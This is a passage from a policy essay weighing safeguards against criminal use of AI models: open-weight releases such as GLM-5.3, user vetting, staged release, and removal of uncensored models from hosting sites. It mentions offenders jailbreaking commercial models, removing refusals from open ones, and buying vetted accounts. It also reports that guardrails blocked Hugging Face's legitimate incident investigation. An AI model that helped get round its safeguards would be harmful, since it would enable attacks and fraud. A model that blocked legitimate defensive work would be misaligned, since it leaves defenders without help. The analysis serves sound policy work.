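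However, nobody can recall an open-weight model. The Italian technology site Noze (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3: the weights, the licence and the benchmark method* that GLM-5.3 had been downloaded 94,403 times by 2 September, about a week after its release. Z.ai's Hugging Face page for the model later showed 410,074 downloads in a month. Many of those downloads will have been repeats or automatic, but a few hundred surviving copies would be enough to keep the model in circulation. Anthropic can correct a mistake in Fable 5's safeguards for every user, but if Z.ai publishes a better-protected GLM-5.3, offenders can keep using the old one.

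Stricter safeguards can also push offenders to models that developers can't monitor. The forum users whom ReliaQuest observed were recommending uncensored models partly because commercial ones had become harder to jailbreak. Saxe's argument about private copies suggests that when offenders switch, investigators lose the developer's records of what they asked for. Offenders who switch also get a weaker model and have to run it themselves. For a hacker who needs the best model, the weaker performance may outweigh the added privacy. A scammer loses hardly anything by switching, so stricter filters on scam messages may do more to hide scammers than to stop them.

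### What six months are worth

Mythos Preview shows how a lag can be useful. Chmura (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* that Anthropic decided on 7 April 2026 to withhold the model, and Noze dates the release of GLM-5.3's weights to 25 August, 20 weeks later. Project Glasswing's defenders used their head start to find thousands of flaws, but finding a flaw protects users only once the software's maker fixes it and they install the fix.

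An example with invented numbers shows what a longer delay could achieve. Suppose that on 1 January a developer finishes a closed model that can find and exploit 1,000 unknown flaws in common software. Each flaw exists on 1,000 computers, so attackers have a million possible ways in. The developer gives the model to defenders, and its safeguards keep everyone else from using it for attacks. An equally capable open-weight model comes out on 1 July.

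By then, software makers have fixed 80% of the flaws, and owners have installed each fix on 70% of the affected computers. Defenders have therefore closed 560,000 of the ways in (80% × 70% = 56%), and 440,000 remain. From July on, any offender who can run the open-weight model can use the remaining ones, and no improvement to the closed model's safeguards will stop him. But he has fewer than half as many ways in as he would have had in January.

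If defenders close the same share of the remaining ways in every month, the share still open after *t* months is:

*share still open = 0.44^(t/6)*

| Capability lag | Share still open when the open-weight model arrives |
|---|---|
| 10 months | 25% |
| 6 months | 44% |
| 4 months | 58% |
| 2 weeks | 94% |

Shortening the lag from six months to four leaves attackers about 140,000 more ways in. That is a serious loss, but a four-month lag still lets defenders close 42% of the ways in. Commercial safeguards lose value gradually as the lag narrows.

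In reality, repairs slow down over time. Careful owners install a fix within days, while some old devices never get one. Publishing a fix also reveals where the flaw was, and attackers may then be able to exploit it with weaker models. In April Chmura expected attacks on known but unrepaired flaws to increase over the following months. That risk exists during the lag as well as after it. The example also assumes that the safeguards stop every attacker for six months. The OALABS case suggests that some would get through, although each would risk losing his account and would leave records behind.

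Defenders have to keep repeating the work because companies constantly release new software and the next closed model may find flaws that the last one missed. In the example, the developer's July model could give defenders another head start if they get it first and it also has strong safeguards.

A delay achieves much less against fraud, because scammers already have models that write well enough.

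### Vetting the users of hacking tools

OpenAI and Anthropic require registration for their strongest hacking models. This slows down anyone who has no respectable organisation to apply through, including skilled criminals who could make good use of such a model. It is less of an obstacle for a state-backed group that can set up a plausible company, or for an employee of an approved organisation who misuses access.

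Vetting also creates accounts that criminals can steal. If the vetted accounts that ReliaQuest saw on sale for up to $600 were real, they would cost less than renting eight chips for a weekend and would give the buyer a better model than GLM-5.3. But the developer could cancel such an account the same day and ask the approved organisation what had happened. Vetting therefore works best when the developer keeps monitoring customers after approving them.

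Commercial safeguards can hinder defenders as well as attackers. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face wanted to use AI to investigate. Axios reports that the guardrails on leading American models interfered with this work, so the company used GLM-5.2. A request to analyse an attack can look much like a request to carry one out, and a company in the middle of an incident can't wait weeks for approval. Developers could reduce this problem by approving likely defenders, such as hospitals' security teams, before they need help.

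The incident also weakens the assumption that every restriction on open-weight models helps defenders. Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 without asking anyone for permission. Attackers can do the same, so the incident doesn't show which side benefits more.

Vetting would have little effect on fraud even if it worked perfectly, because a scammer who needs a convincing invoice has no reason to apply for a model that builds browser exploits.

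### Z.ai's staged release

Z.ai tried temporary vetting. When it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it limited the most sensitive cybersecurity functions to selected partners and verified users under a "trusted access" programme, according to KrASIA. It promised to release the weights in about two weeks, and Noze dates their release to 11 days after the announcement.

The short delay held back every offender who wanted a private copy, regardless of skill, but only while it lasted. In the invented example, two weeks of repairs close only about 6% of the ways in.

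The delay may have helped in other ways. On the day of the announcement, Z.ai opened a site disclosing vulnerabilities that it said its models had found. Axios reports more than 2,400 of them, over 1,000 critical or high in severity, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Such work could make a delay much more valuable, but two weeks is a short time for maintainers to write fixes and for users to install them.

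A staged release also gives a developer a last chance to change its mind. On its page for GLM-5.3, Z.ai says the model's hacking ability developed "faster than we expected", so the company seems not to have known how capable the model would be. Tests with outside partners could reveal a danger while the weights are still private, but this protects the public only if the developer is willing to cancel the release when the results are bad. Z.ai published the weights even though it acknowledged that it wouldn't be able to control how people modified or used the model.

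Noze describes the GLM-5.3 licence as almost identical to the MIT licence, a standard licence that lets people use, change and sell software freely. Its one added condition applies to businesses that give other people access to the model and whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeds $10 billion over 12 consecutive months. These businesses must pass a security review, whose scope Z.ai decides, before using the model commercially.

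Ordinary offenders don't earn $10 billion a year, so the licence condition wouldn't affect them directly. It could affect them indirectly if Z.ai required large cloud companies to watch for abuse of the GLM-5.3 copies they host, but offenders could then go to a smaller host. The licence also exempts businesses that only pass requests to a model hosted by someone else, which is how a criminal wrapper works.

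GLM-5.3-Flash, the smaller version, lacks even that condition. Z.ai published it under the plain MIT licence, and by 2 September people had downloaded it 441,348 times, nearly five times as often as the full model. An Anthropic researcher used this version to build a series of Chrome exploits for about $20. An offender who found the full model's terms or hardware requirements inconvenient could use Flash instead.

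### What hosting sites can do

Hugging Face doesn't make most of the models it hosts, but it decides which ones stay up. In July 2026, ThreatDown found thousands of models there openly labelled as uncensored, which shows that Hugging Face was not systematically deleting models just because someone had removed their refusals.

Deleting these models would mainly slow down casual users, who search for a word such as "uncensored" and download whatever is popular. That group could include novice scammers as well as many people with no criminal purpose. It is also the group for which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes deletion as a significant barrier. A novice who finds nothing on the best-known site may give up or may download a file elsewhere that contains malware.

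Taking down Hugging Face models labeled as having no refusals would hardly hinder a determined offender. He could use another site, ask for a copy on a forum, or download the original model and remove the refusals himself. Uploaders could also keep their models on Hugging Face under less obvious names, and its staff would then have to test models for refusals instead of searching for labels. Testing a small model takes little work, but testing thousands would take a good deal, and security researchers would want exceptions.

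Removing uncensored models from hosting sites might even benefit sellers of criminal LLM services. They need only one copy of a model, which they can keep on their own machines. If free copies became harder to find, more novices would have a reason to pay for a subscription. Some offenders could then depend more on criminal services, which police can at least try to shut down.

Hosting rules are likely to work better for large models than for small ones, which fit on a memory stick and can spread through any file-sharing site. GLM-5.3 takes up about 753 gigabytes even in a compact format, and few sites will host public downloads of that size for free. People can still share the files directly with one another, but the downloads would be slower and less reliable.

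Large models also have fewer versions to check. Z.ai's page listed three fine-tuned and 37 compressed versions of GLM-5.3. Uploaders don't always declare which model they started from, but staff could examine 40 versions by hand. A site that didn't want to remove thousands of small models could start with uncensored copies of the newest large ones. Deleting those would inconvenience fewer hobbyists and slow the hackers for whom a few months' delay still matters.
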